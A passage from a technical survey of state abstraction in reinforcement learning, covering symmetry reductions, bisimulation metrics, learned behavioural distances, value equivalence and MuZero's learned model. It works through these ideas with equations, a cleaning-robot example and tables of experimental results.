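up to logarithmic factors, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $C$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. The proof applies this bound to the abstract MDP, where the numbers are smaller, and lifts the resulting policy. If the symmetries move every state but leave the number of actions and successors alone, the bound shrinks by a factor of $|G|$. A single reflection, as in CartPole, would thus roughly halve it. A matching argument reduces the lower bound, which is the number of episodes that any algorithm needs in the worst case. For continuous problems, the number of small regions needed to cover the space replaces the number of states.

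These are guarantees for the worst problem of a given size, so they don't say how many episodes an ordinary learner would waste on a particular symmetrical problem. Mazouz and colleagues tested this on a ring of $N$ cells, some with mines and one with the goal. The symmetry-aware agent sees every ring rotated so that the goal is in the same place. The theory gives a factor of $N$, but the measured savings didn't follow it:

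| Cells in the ring | Steps to converge, ordinary agent | Steps to converge, symmetry-aware agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 281 | 290 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 485 | 405 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1,444 | 617 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 177,334 | 2,157 | 82 |

There was no benefit on the smallest ring, but on the largest the benefit was twice the theoretical factor. Results on Rubik's cubes were similar. Treating the 24 rotations of the whole cube as one state made almost no difference on the ordinary 3×3×3 cube, which both agents solved about 99% of the time. On the 5×5×5 cube, it raised the success rate from 43% to 84%. Using symmetry therefore seems to help most in large problems.

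In the ring, rotation is a symmetry only because the goal's position is part of the state and rotates with everything else. If the goal were fixed at one cell, rotation would change the reward.

### Broken and unknown symmetries

Exact symmetry of a whole problem is uncommon. In *SMDP Homomorphisms*, Ravindran and Barto call their conditions "very strict" and note that they often permit only trivial reductions. They therefore look for homomorphisms in parts of a problem. In one example, an agent has to collect an object from each of five similar rooms. The full problem has no useful homomorphism, but the agent can learn one policy for fetching an object and leaving a room, and then lift it to each room. Their later paper, *Approximate Homomorphisms*, relaxes the conditions.

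Assuming a symmetry that doesn't hold can do damage far from where it fails. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, give the example of an obstacle in an otherwise symmetrical space. An agent that rotates its plan may walk into it. To bound the damage, they average the rewards and transitions over all the supposed symmetries and compare the resulting MDP with the true one. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the error in the reward for a state and action, $\epsilon_P$ the error in the transition probabilities, and $V_{\max}$ the largest possible value. Then

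$$\max_{s,a} |Q^*_{\text{true}} - Q^*_{\text{averaged}}| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \max_{s,a} \left( \epsilon_R + 2\gamma V_{\max}\, \epsilon_P \right)$$

For the cart-pole task with a bonus on the left, averaging gives a bonus of 0.05 on both sides. The reward is off by 0.05, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the values are off by at most 0.5. But the averaged problem gives the agent no reason to prefer the left.

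Chang and colleagues train two predictors of what happens next, one of which must respect the symmetry. The agent stops using the symmetry wherever their predictions differ by an unusually large amount. This method outperformed both methods that enforce the symmetry strictly and methods that relax it everywhere, in grid worlds, locomotion and manipulation. It suits symmetries that fail locally, as with the obstacle. A bonus for one side is harder to handle because the symmetry then gives the wrong rewards everywhere except at the exact centre, so the agent can use it almost nowhere.

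Sometimes nobody has specified the symmetry. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran, in *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that finding the symmetries of an MDP is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are identical except for the names of their nodes. Existing graph software handles this problem well in the average case, but it needs a full description of the MDP, which a robot with a camera doesn't have. Even a known symmetry is hard to use from images. For example, when a drawer is rotated on a table, no rotation of the camera image reproduces the drawer's new appearance.

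Liu, Yao and colleagues learn such transformations from 100,000 recorded steps per task in *MIRROR* (October 2026). Each record holds an image, an action, the next image and the reward. The system transforms the images and the action but leaves the reward unchanged, while a second network is trained to distinguish altered records from real ones. A transformation that doesn't fit the task's rewards should therefore be easier to detect. Further penalties make successive transformations combine correctly and prevent the system from learning to change nothing. On four simulated tabletop tasks, robots that imitated demonstrations succeeded 85.12% of the time with the learned symmetry and 80.48% without it. Liu and colleagues still had to choose the type of symmetry, rotation in the plane, in advance.

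## Measuring near-equivalence and learning it with neural networks

Under exact bisimulation, a tiny difference in reward can split a class, just as the small effect of the vase fragments did. Suppose the designer of the cleaning robot keeps the dish reward but adds 0.001 for each step that the vase is whole. The vase now affects the reward, so bisimulation needs six classes instead of three. But the bonus adds up to at most 0.01, and a robot that follows the old three-class plan loses at most 0.009.

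Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the numbers in a model usually come from experiments or rough estimates, so states that truly match may not match in the model. They replace the yes-or-no test for bisimilarity with a distance between states, which is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar and grows gradually as their rewards and transitions diverge.

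### A distance between states

The distance $d$ is the solution of

$$d(s, t) = \max_a \Big[ |R(s, a) - R(t, a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(T(\cdot \mid s, a),\, T(\cdot \mid t, a)\big) \Big]$$

The first term compares immediate rewards, and the second compares where the action leads. The maximum picks the action for which the two states differ most. Ferns and colleagues suggest weights of $1 - \gamma$ and $\gamma$ for the two terms. Later papers often use 1 and $\gamma$, as here, which puts distances on the same scale as values.

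$W_d$ is the Wasserstein, or Kantorovich, distance between two probability distributions. If each distribution is a pile of sand spread over the states, $W_d$ is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where moving a unit of sand from state $u$ to state $v$ takes $d(u, v)$ units of work. Shifting a given amount of probability therefore takes almost no work between nearly equivalent states but a lot between very different ones.

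Since $d$ appears on both sides, the equation defines it as a fixed point, much as the Bellman equation defines values. One can compute it similarly, by starting from zero and applying the equation repeatedly.

In the house with the vase bonus, the rewards of a clean state with a whole vase and a clean state with a broken vase differ by 0.001. Washing changes neither state, so the distance between them satisfies $d = 0.001 + 0.9d$, which gives $d = 0.01$. Walking gives the same distance, and rushing gives a smaller one because it breaks the vase.

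A second case needs the sand. It uses the plain dish reward, and fragments of a broken vase again lower the chance that walking succeeds from 0.8 to 0.79. Let $x$ be the distance between (hall, dirty, whole) and (hall, dirty, broken).

1. A clean state is 10 away from a dirty hall, because a robot that kept washing would earn 1 per step in the first and nothing in the second.
2. A dirty kitchen is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ away from a dirty hall, because washing leads to a clean dish in one and changes nothing in the other.
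3. To match the two outcomes of walking, 0.99 of the probability has to move only between states that differ in the vase, at a cost of $x$ per unit. (The two kitchen states are also $x$ apart.) The other 0.01 has to move between rooms, at a cost of 9 per unit.
4. So $x = 0.9\,(0.99x + 0.01 \times 9)$, which gives $x \approx 0.74$.

Ferns and colleagues prove that the distance limits how much optimal values can differ:

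$$|V^*(s) - V^*(t)| \le d(s, t)$$

The proof is by induction on the number of passes, like the one for exact bisimulation. The new step is that, if the bound holds after $k$ passes, moving probability from one state to another changes the expected value by at most the probability moved times the distance between the two states.

The bound is tight for the two clean states, whose values are 10.01 and 10. It is loose in the second case, where both dirty-hall states have value 8.1, and looser still for a dirty kitchen and a dirty hall, which are 9 apart but differ in value by only 0.9. This happens because the distance takes a maximum over actions, so it depends on what happens if the robot washes in the hall, even though washing there is never optimal.

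To build an abstraction, one can pick a few seed states and merge every other state with a seed at most $\epsilon$ away. The values of the abstract MDP are then off by at most $2\epsilon/(1 - \gamma)$. With the vase bonus, $\epsilon = 0.01$ recovers the three dish classes. The error bound is 0.2, but the actual error is about 0.005.

Like bisimulation, the distance depends on the reward. Two clean states that differ only in the vase are 0 apart under the plain dish reward and 10 apart under the vase reward.

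The bisimulation metric is also slow to compute. Each pass solves a transport problem for every action and every pair of states, so the work grows faster than the fourth power of the number of states. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2005) extended the definition and its value bounds to continuous states, but a robot with camera input still needs an approximation.

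### Learning the distance from samples

Deep reinforcement learning uses an encoder, a neural network $\phi$ that turns an observation such as an image into a short list of numbers. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods that followed Ferns as different ways to train $\phi$ so that the distance between two encodings matches the distance between the situations they encode.

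DeepMDP, by Carles Gelada and colleagues (2019), pursued a similar aim without computing distances between pairs. From its encoding of an observation $x$ and an action $a$, it predicts the reward $r$ and the encoding of the next observation $x'$. Training minimises

$$\big(\hat R(\phi(x), a) - r\big)^2 - \log \hat P\big(\phi(x') \mid \phi(x), a\big)$$

The two terms correspond to the two conditions for bisimulation. The second is called self-prediction because its target is the network's own encoding rather than the raw image, so the network doesn't have to predict the wallpaper.

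In 2020, Pablo Samuel Castro removed the maximum over actions. His on-policy distance compares the average reward and the average transitions under the agent's current policy $\pi$:

$$d_\pi(s, t) = |R^\pi(s) - R^\pi(t)| + \gamma\, W_{d_\pi}\big(T^\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, T^\pi(\cdot \mid t)\big)$$

It bounds differences in $V^\pi$ instead of $V^*$. If the cleaning robot behaves optimally, the distance between a dirty kitchen and a dirty hall falls from 9 to 0.9, exactly the difference in value. But the distance depends on the policy as well as the reward. For the robot that washes a dirty dish only if the vase is whole, the two dirty-kitchen states are 9 apart, although bisimulation merges them.

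Deep Bisimulation for Control, or DBC, by Amy Zhang, Rowan McAllister and colleagues (2021), trained an encoder on a version of this distance. It draws two recorded steps at random and adjusts the encoder so that

$$\|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_1 \approx |r_1 - r_2| + \gamma\, W_2(\hat P_1, \hat P_2)$$

$\hat P_1$ and $\hat P_2$ are the learned model's predictions of the next encodings. DBC treats both as Gaussian, with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, so that a variant of the Wasserstein distance can be computed as $\sqrt{\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \|\sigma_1 - \sigma_2\|^2}$ without solving a transport problem.

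DBC's best-known test put greyscale videos of natural scenes behind simulated robots, then switched to videos the agent had not seen. The moving background has no effect on the reward, so a good encoder should ignore it. DBC became a standard baseline for this kind of robustness, but it did less well on a running task with a plain background.

MICo, by Castro and colleagues (2021), dropped the transport problem. It independently samples one next state for each of the two states being compared and uses the distance between the samples. This needs only recorded steps, but it can give a state a positive distance from itself. If a state leads with equal probability to two states that are 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance between this distribution and itself is 0, but two independent samples differ half the time, so their expected distance is at least 0.5. SimSR (2022) keeps the sampling but measures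 the angle between encodings, so the distance from an encoding to itself is zero.

### Sparse rewards and collapse

A distance built from rewards distinguishes few states when rewards are rare. Suppose a robot early in its training has never washed a dirty dish in the kitchen. Every reward so far has been 0, so all the states it has visited look equivalent, and training pushes their encodings together. The policy's only input is the encoding, so once the kitchen and the hall are encoded the same way, the robot can't learn to wash in the kitchen and rush in the hall. This makes it harder to find the reward that would separate the two.

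*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) shows how small on-policy distances can become when rewards are sparse. Under any policy, the largest on-policy distance is at most the largest difference in average reward between states, divided by $1 - \gamma$. If transitions are deterministic, the average distance between states that the policy visits equals their average difference in reward divided by $1 - \gamma$. For example, suppose transitions are deterministic and one visited state in a thousand gives a reward of 1, while the rest give 0. Two random visited states then have different rewards about 0.2% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, their average distance is about 0.02, compared with an upper bound of 10.

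The original distance of Ferns and colleagues avoids this in principle, because it takes a maximum over all actions, including those the policy never takes. But an agent can't learn that distance from data without rewards.

The convergence proof for DBC assumes that the policy keeps improving. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong object that a collapsed encoder can prevent this improvement. They also found the opposite failure, in which encodings grow without limit. If the learned model predicts next encodings that are further apart than the current ones, the training target grows, the encoder spreads its encodings further apart to match, and the cycle repeats.

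They proposed three repairs:

- They limit the size of every encoding, so that no two can be further apart than the largest distance the rewards allow. This stops the runaway growth.
- They pay the agent an extra reward when its model predicts the next encoding badly. The agent then explores, and rewards differ between states even before it finds the real one. The extra reward should fade as the predictions improve.
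- They train a second network to infer the agent's action from the encodings before and after it. A collapsed encoding would make this impossible.

The third repair makes the representation less reward-relative. In the house, a robot that has just changed rooms can tell whether it walked or rushed only by checking whether the vase has broken. An encoder that supports this inference must keep track of the vase, even though the vase is irrelevant to the dish reward.

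The repairs worked on tasks designed to provoke the failure. In one, the agent balances a pole but earns a reward only when the pole's angle is within 1% of the usual range. DBC failed at this even without distractions, while soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with no bisimulation loss, succeeded. When random numbers swamped the state description, SAC failed too, but the repaired method still learned the task. On Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, no method succeeded without the exploration reward. Even with that reward, DBC was unstable until the size limit was added. On two simulated robots that learn from images, the repaired method beat DBC with and without video backgrounds, but it beat SAC only with the videos, and only slightly.

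*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) proposes a newer repair, which replaces the difference in observed rewards with the difference in rewards predicted by a learned model. According to the accompanying theorem, distances do not collapse to zero as long as the predictions contain some random error. This guarantee is modest because, if all the true rewards are zero, the separation between states comes from these errors and need not reflect anything useful about the task.

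### Does the distance itself help?

Most of these methods combine a distance loss with other components, such as self-prediction, so good scores alone don't show that the distance is responsible. In June 2025, Luo and colleagues tested this with five distance-based methods, plus SAC and DeepMDP, on 370 combinations of simulated control tasks and types of noise.

DBC was consistently the worst of the seven methods. SimSR did best when agents received a list of measurements, and RAP did best on most tasks with images, but SAC and DeepMDP were competitive on both. Greyscale video backgrounds, the usual test of robustness, were hardly more difficult than plain ones. This weakens the earlier evidence, because an agent can do well on that test without being especially good at ignoring distractions.

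A simple change to DeepMDP then closed most of the gap to SimSR. Layer normalisation rescales each encoding to a standard mean and spread. These are the scores, out of 1,000, on six tasks with noisy measurements:

| Task | DeepMDP | DeepMDP, normalised | SimSR | DBC, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 929 | 995 | 1,000 | 944 |
| Turn an object with a finger (easy) | 327 | 955 | 927 | 194 |
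| Turn an object with a finger (hard) | 168 | 926 | 885 | 96 |
| Run on two legs | 348 | 776 | 761 | 343 |
| Run on four legs | 381 | 891 | 847 | 291 |
| Hop on one leg | 31 | 195 | 234 | 6 |

SimSR has its own form of normalisation and also uses self-prediction. When Luo and colleagues removed the self-prediction, its performance dropped sharply.

Their most direct test trained a separate encoder on the distance loss alone, while an ordinary SAC agent collected the data. To measure how well an encoder ignores noise, they compared the average distance between encodings of random observations, $N$, with the average distance between encodings of observations that differ only in noise, $P$. The score is $(N - P)/(N + P)$, which is 1 for a perfect encoder. The distance losses removed some noise, but less than self-prediction alone did, and adding them to self-prediction generally did not improve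 results.

The tasks were mostly locomotion with SAC as the base algorithm, so the result may not carry over to other domains such as board games. For tasks like these, it suggests that training an encoder to predict its own encoding of the next state already provides most of the benefit the distance was meant to provide.

A month later, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the on-policy distance is wrongly defined because it averages the rewards in each state before comparing them. Suppose the policy chooses with equal probability between an action with reward 0 and one with reward 1, while in another state every action has reward 0.5. The averages are equal, so the reward term is zero, although the choice of action matters only in the first state. The new definition instead compares the rewards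 of individual actions and averages the differences, which gives 0.5. By the same rule, the first state is also 0.5 away from itself. The method compares encodings of state-action pairs, and it learns how much weight to give to immediate rewards and to next states instead of fixing the weights in advance.

They put the old and new versions of MICo and SimSR on top of DrQ-v2, an algorithm that learns from altered copies of its images, and trained them for a million steps on nine control tasks with ordinary backgrounds:

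| Method | Average score over nine tasks | Tasks with a higher score than DrQ-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 alone | 401 | – |
| MICo, original | 298 | 2 |
| MICo, revised | 527 | 8 |
| SimSR, original | 311 | 2 |
| SimSR, revised | 513 | 9 |
| TACO | 560 | 9 |

The original distances made DrQ-v2 worse on seven of the nine tasks, and the revised ones helped on almost all of them. Each of the four MICo and SimSR averages comes from only three training runs per task. TACO, which learns encodings that are informative about future states and uses no bisimulation distance, still had the highest average, although its scores come from an earlier paper. The comparison also lacks a normalised, self-predicting agent built on DrQ-v2, the kind of baseline that did well in the study by Luo and colleagues. The revised distances therefore improve on the original ones, but the comparison doesn't show whether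 they add anything to self-prediction.

### How fine should an abstraction be?

A distance says how much detail an abstraction loses, but not how much an agent can afford to lose. Rosas proposes an answer that changes during learning. An agent that plans with classes can have wrong values for two reasons: it hasn't finished solving the abstract problem, or the abstract problem differs from the real one. If $\bar V$ stands for the values it has computed so far, carried back to the original states, then

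$$\max_s |\bar V(s) - V^*(s)| \le \frac{1}{1 - \gamma} \big( \text{learning error} + \text{abstraction error} \big)$$

The learning error is the largest change that one more pass of value iteration would make to the abstract values. The abstraction error is a bisimulation distance between states and the states that represent them. This distance matches each action with its closest counterpart, as an MDP homomorphism does.

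Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the abstraction error is 0.05. With a learning error of 0.5, the bound is 5.5, nearly all of it from unfinished planning. When the learning error falls to 0.05 too, the bound is 1, and further planning with the same classes can at best halve it. Rosas therefore has the agent switch to a finer abstraction when the learning error falls to the size of the abstraction error.

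To get a series of finer and finer abstractions, Rosas uses rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression. It asks how few bits are enough to describe something with a given average error. The abstraction assigns states $S$ and actions $A$ to abstract states $\bar S$ and abstract actions $\bar A$, possibly with probabilities, and minimises

$$I(\bar S; S) + \lambda\, I(\bar A; S, A \mid \bar S) + \beta\, \bar\Delta$$

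The first term is the number of bits that the abstract state retains about the real one. If the eight states of the house are equally likely, distinguishing all of them takes 3 bits, distinguishing only the three dish classes takes 1.5, and distinguishing only the two vase classes takes 1. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the number of additional bits that the abstract action retains. The last term, $\bar\Delta$, is the average bisimulation distance between a state-action pair and the pair that represents it. When $\beta$ is small, saving bits matters most and the abstraction is coarse. Raising $\beta$ makes it finer, and in the limit of zero error, with hard assignments, it becomes an exact bisimulation or homomorphism.

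Rosas tested the method on three small problems. In Four Rooms, an agent walks to a goal in one of four connected rooms. In Taxi, it picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. In DoorKey, it has to fetch a key before it can go through a door. The table gives the share of the original state-action pairs that each abstraction effectively keeps, measured for the adaptive method at the first check at which its policy was optimal:

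| Problem | State-action pairs | Exact bisimulation | Exact homomorphism | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 100% | 95% | 32% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 100% | 33% | 16% |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 100% | 20% | 13% |

Exact bisimulation merges nothing in any of the three problems. The adaptive method does much better, partly because it only has to support an optimal policy, while the exact methods preserve all the values. The agent can discard mostly information about states in Four Rooms, mostly information about actions in Taxi, and both in DoorKey. Taxi needed a relatively fine abstraction before performance improved at all.

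These experiments assume that the agent knows all the rewards and transition probabilities, and they compute the distances exactly before planning. That can take more computation than solving the original problem, so for now the method is more useful for measuring how much information a task requires than for saving computation. The switching rule in the experiments also uses the average error, whereas the theorem requires the worst-case error. When all states have equal weight, the worst-case error can be as many times the average as there are states, which is 416 in Four Rooms.

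A fourth test varied the size of the problem. An operator looks after a ring of two to seven computers, each more likely to fail when its neighbours are down, and can reboot one at a time. The reward is the share of computers running, minus a penalty for each reboot. As the ring grew, the abstraction needed a smaller share of the full information to reach 99% of the best return. It mostly kept the local pattern of failures and the number of computers that were down.

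## Keeping only what predicts value: value equivalence and MuZero

An agent that looks ahead uses a world model to work out how much reward each plan would bring, and then picks the best plan. If the model gets those amounts right, its other mistakes don't affect which plan the agent picks. This is the argument for the least demanding reward-relative view, that a world model need only get values right. Bisimulation is stricter because it also requires the right probability of reaching each class of equivalent states.

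The argument is strongest when the model is too small to describe everything, as it is in any realistic environment. Models are usually trained by maximum likelihood, which picks the candidate model that gives the observed transitions the highest probability. This spreads the model's capacity over every detail that varies, whether or not it affects reward. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) prove in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that maximum likelihood can fail to select a candidate that would have been perfect for planning.

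Suppose a state leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, so the next state is worth 5 on average. One model gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, for an average of 6. Another predicts that the state always leads to a third state, which is worth 5. Only the second model gives the right value, but maximum likelihood selects the first because the second assigns zero probability to the observed transitions.

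### Matching Bellman updates

A model $\tilde m$ consists of predicted rewards $\tilde R$ and predicted transition probabilities $\tilde T$. For a policy $\pi$, one Bellman update in the model turns a function $v$ on states into

$$(\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \Big[ \tilde R(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s') \Big]$$

The same formula with the true rewards and probabilities gives the correct update, $\mathcal{T}_\pi v$. A planner that computes values by repeated passes performs only such updates. If a model gives the correct updates for every policy and function that the planner uses, the planner will reach the same answer as with the true model. Grimm and colleagues call such a model value equivalent to the environment.

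Their 2020 definition covers a single update. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, extended it to $k$ updates in a row. For a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, the class of value-equivalent models is

$$\mathcal{M}^k(\Pi, \mathcal{V}) = \{ \tilde m : \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^k v = \mathcal{T}_\pi^k v \ \text{ for all } \pi \in \Pi,\ v \in \mathcal{V} \}$$

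Each extra policy or function adds equations that a model must satisfy, so the class of value-equivalent models can only shrink or stay the same. For $k = 1$, it contains only the true model once $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}$ contain all policies and all functions. The test functions from Chen and Jiang's completeness proof show this when applied to single states instead of classes of states, because any error in a model's rewards or transition probabilities violates at least one of the equations.

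A finite number of policies and functions is enough. Every policy mixes the available actions state by state, so one policy for each action (always wash, always walk, always rush) covers them all. A function that is a weighted sum of functions already in $\mathcal{V}$ adds no new constraint. Grimm and colleagues show that, if the rewards are known, $m$ independent policies and $n$ independent functions leave at most

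$$|S|\,\big(|S|\,|A| - mn\big)$$

transition probabilities free to vary. The house has 8 states and 3 actions, so a model of it has 168 free probabilities. With the three single-action policies, two functions leave at most 144 of them free, and eight functions leave none.

For larger $k$, the class may contain wrong models even when it is defined over all policies and functions. Suppose two states have equal rewards and each leads only to itself. A model in which each leads to the other gets every transition wrong, but it gives the correct two-step update for every function.

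The 2020 paper tested the principle on three small problems: Four Rooms, CartPole and Catch, in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. An agent collected data by acting at random, and two models of the same limited size learned from it, one by maximum likelihood and the other by matching Bellman updates. The model trained to match Bellman updates generally led to better policies, especially when the models were very small. This is cleaner evidence for the economical view than the success of any large system, because only the training objective differed.

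### The right value from the wrong world

Suppose the two possible outcomes in the earlier example are states called Low and High, which give rewards of 0 and 1 per step forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, they are worth 0 and 10. A third state, Middle, gives 0.5 per step forever and is worth 5. From the starting state, the agent moves to Low or High with equal probability in the world, but always moves to Middle in the model. If the first step brings no reward, the starting state is worth $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ in both the world and the model.

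The error shows up only with a function for which Middle is not exactly halfway between Low and High:

| Function | Low | High | Middle | Update in the world | Update in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0 | 10 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Original values, doubled, plus 1 | 1 | 21 | 11 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Values if only Middle gives a reward | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 |

The second row passes because doubling all the values and adding a constant doesn't create an independent test. The third row comes from a new reward of 1 per step in Middle and 0 elsewhere. An agent that used the old model to pursue this reward would head for the starting state to try to get to Middle, but would never reach Middle.

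Bisimulation compares states within one world, while value equivalence compares two models of that world. If the world had a second starting state that really does lead to Middle every time, the two starting states would have equal values, but bisimulation would still separate them. Low, High and Middle have different rewards, so they belong to different classes, and the two starting states reach those classes with different probabilities. The bisimulation distance between the starting states is 4.5, as large as their value, because it includes how far half the probability must move from Middle to Low and the other half from Middle to High. An abstract model that preserves bisimulation therefore still contains the fork.

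### Which values have to match

Most functions on the states of an environment are not the value function of any policy. A planner that only ever evaluates policies could ignore them. In their 2021 paper, Grimm and colleagues therefore let $k$ go to infinity. Repeated updates for a policy converge to its value function whatever function they start from, so the set $\mathcal{V}$ drops out of the definition:

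$$\mathcal{M}^\infty(\Pi) = \{ \tilde m : \tilde V^\pi = V^\pi \ \text{ for all } \pi \in \Pi \}$$

Here $\tilde V^\pi$ is the value function of $\pi$ in the model. A model in this class is properly value equivalent for the policies in $\Pi$. We can check this by applying the model's update once to the true value function $V^\pi$ of each policy. If the update leaves $V^\pi$ unchanged, then $V^\pi$ solves the model's Bellman equation, whose only solution is $\tilde V^\pi$.

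Unlike the one-step class, this class can contain many models even when $\Pi$ includes every policy. The model with the sure move to Middle is one of them. Grimm and colleagues also trained such a model for a version of Four Rooms with random movement. Simulated paths in the model contained many diagonal steps, which the real environment does not allow, but every policy had the same value in both.

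Planning in a properly value-equivalent model yields an optimal policy for the world if $\Pi$ contains every deterministic policy. Each deterministic policy then has the same value in the model as in the world, so the best one in the model is also the best one in the world. Every MDP has an optimal deterministic policy, so this one is optimal among all policies. Leaving out even one deterministic policy breaks the guarantee, because that policy might be the only optimal one and the model might undervalue it.

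Matching only deterministic policies allows more models than matching all policies, including those that choose at random. In Four Rooms, this led to better plans when the models were small.

Proper value equivalence for every deterministic policy is sufficient for optimal planning but not necessary, as the house example shows. Suppose a model of the house is correct except that rushing leaves the vase whole. Under the dish reward, it gives the correct value for every policy that ignores the vase, so a planner that considers only those policies ranks them correctly. One policy that does depend on the vase is to rush from the hall, then wash if the dish is dirty and the vase is whole, and walk otherwise. Starting in the hall with a dirty dish and a whole vase, this policy is worth 8.1 in the model but 0 in the world, where rushing breaks the vase and the robot never washes the dish. The model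 therefore fails the test for all deterministic policies, although its optimal plan is still correct.

Under the vase reward, the same model is useless for choosing an action, because all three actions seem to keep the vase whole. The planner faces the same tie as in the one-state abstract MDP.

A learned model will seldom match any value exactly. Grimm, Barreto and Singh (2022), in *Approximate Value Equivalence*, prove that if the model's value for each policy is off by at most $\epsilon$, then the optimal plan in the model falls at most $2\epsilon$ short in the world. The model may undervalue the truly best policy by $\epsilon$ and overvalue its own choice by $\epsilon$. They also cover an agent that has only estimates of the true value functions. If each estimate is off by at most $\epsilon_v$, and the model's $k$-step updates of these estimates are off by at most $\epsilon$, the loss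 is at most

$$\frac{2\,(\epsilon + 2\gamma^k \epsilon_v)}{1 - \gamma^k}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\epsilon_v = 0.1$, this is 4.6 for one-step updates and about 0.8 for five-step updates. Longer updates rely less on the estimates, but their error may be harder to keep at 0.05.

Requiring a model to match more functions brings the constraints closer to those that planning requires, but a small model will then match each function less well. In Four Rooms, the smallest models sometimes planned better when they had fewer functions to match.

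All these guarantees assume that the agent's only goal is to maximize its expected return. In *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023) prove that proper value equivalence guarantees optimal planning only for this goal. Suppose an agent instead scores each option by its average value minus a tenth of its variance. An even gamble between 0 and 10 has an average of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores 2.5, which is worse than a certain 4. If the model replaces the gamble with a certain 5, the agent wrongly chooses the gamble. They also show that matching the whole distribution of returns would fix this for any attitude to risk. That is intractable in general, so their practical method matches selected statistics of the distribution.

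### How MuZero works

The best-known value-equivalent agent is MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, developed at DeepMind. The paper appeared in *Nature* in 2020. MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, looked ahead in board games by using the exact rules to simulate moves. MuZero looks ahead in a model that it learns from experience. The model has three parts, all of them neural networks:

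| Function | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Representation $h$ | Observations so far | Hidden state $s^0$ |
| Dynamics $g$ | Hidden state $s^{k-1}$, action $a^k$ | Reward $r^k$, next hidden state $s^k$ |
| Prediction $f$ | Hidden state $s^k$ | Policy $p^k$, value $v^k$ |

A hidden state is a block of numbers with no prescribed meaning. It doesn't have to correspond to a board position or to any real state of the environment.

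To choose an action, MuZero runs Monte Carlo tree search, a method that builds a tree of possible futures one branch at a time:

1. The representation function turns the observations so far into the root of the tree.
2. Starting at the root, the search moves down the tree. At each hidden state, it picks the action with the highest score, explained below.
3. When it reaches an action that it has not tried there, the dynamics function predicts the reward and the next hidden state, and the prediction function estimates the value and policy at that new state.
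4. The search uses the new value and the rewards on the path to update its estimates for the actions that led there.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, 800 times per move in board games and 50 times in Atari games. The agent then picks a real action at random, favouring those that the search tried most often.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give the score as

$$Q(s, a) + c\, p(a \mid s)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s, b)}}{1 + N(s, a)}$$

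$Q$ is the current estimate of the action's value, $p$ is the action's probability under the predicted policy, $N$ counts how often the search has tried each action, and $c$ is about 1.25. For example, suppose the search has tried one action ten times, with $Q = 0.5$ and $p = 0.2$, and another twice, with $Q = 0.4$ and $p = 0.8$. The scores are about 0.58 and 1.55, so the search tries the second action next. As an action's count grows, the second term shrinks and the estimated value matters more.

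Training uses recorded experience. MuZero takes a moment $t$ from a past game, encodes the observations up to that point, and then unrolls the model for $K = 5$ steps, feeding it the actions that the agent really took. At each step, it compares three predictions with three targets. The loss is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[ \ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) \Big] + c' \|\theta\|^2$$

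- The reward loss $\ell^r$ compares the predicted reward with the observed reward $u$.
- The value loss $\ell^v$ compares the predicted value with $z$. In board games, $z$ is the final result. In Atari games, it is the discounted sum of the next $n$ rewards plus the search's estimate of the value after that.
- The policy loss $\ell^p$ compares the predicted policy with $\pi$, which reflects how often the search tried each action.
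- The last term keeps the network parameters $\theta$ small.

All three networks learn from this one loss. The search improves on the predicted policy, the improved policy becomes the training target, and better predictions then improve the search.

No term in MuZero's loss trains the model to reconstruct an observation or predict the next one. A MuZero robot with the dish reward could leave the vase out of its hidden state without raising its loss, provided that its behaviour didn't depend on the vase. The loss doesn't require this omission, so the hidden state might still include the vase.

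### What the loss guarantees

Grimm and colleagues prove that reducing a version of MuZero's loss also reduces a bound on the failure of proper value equivalence. For the agent's current policy $\pi$, they measure that failure as

$$\| V^\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^K V^\pi \|,$$

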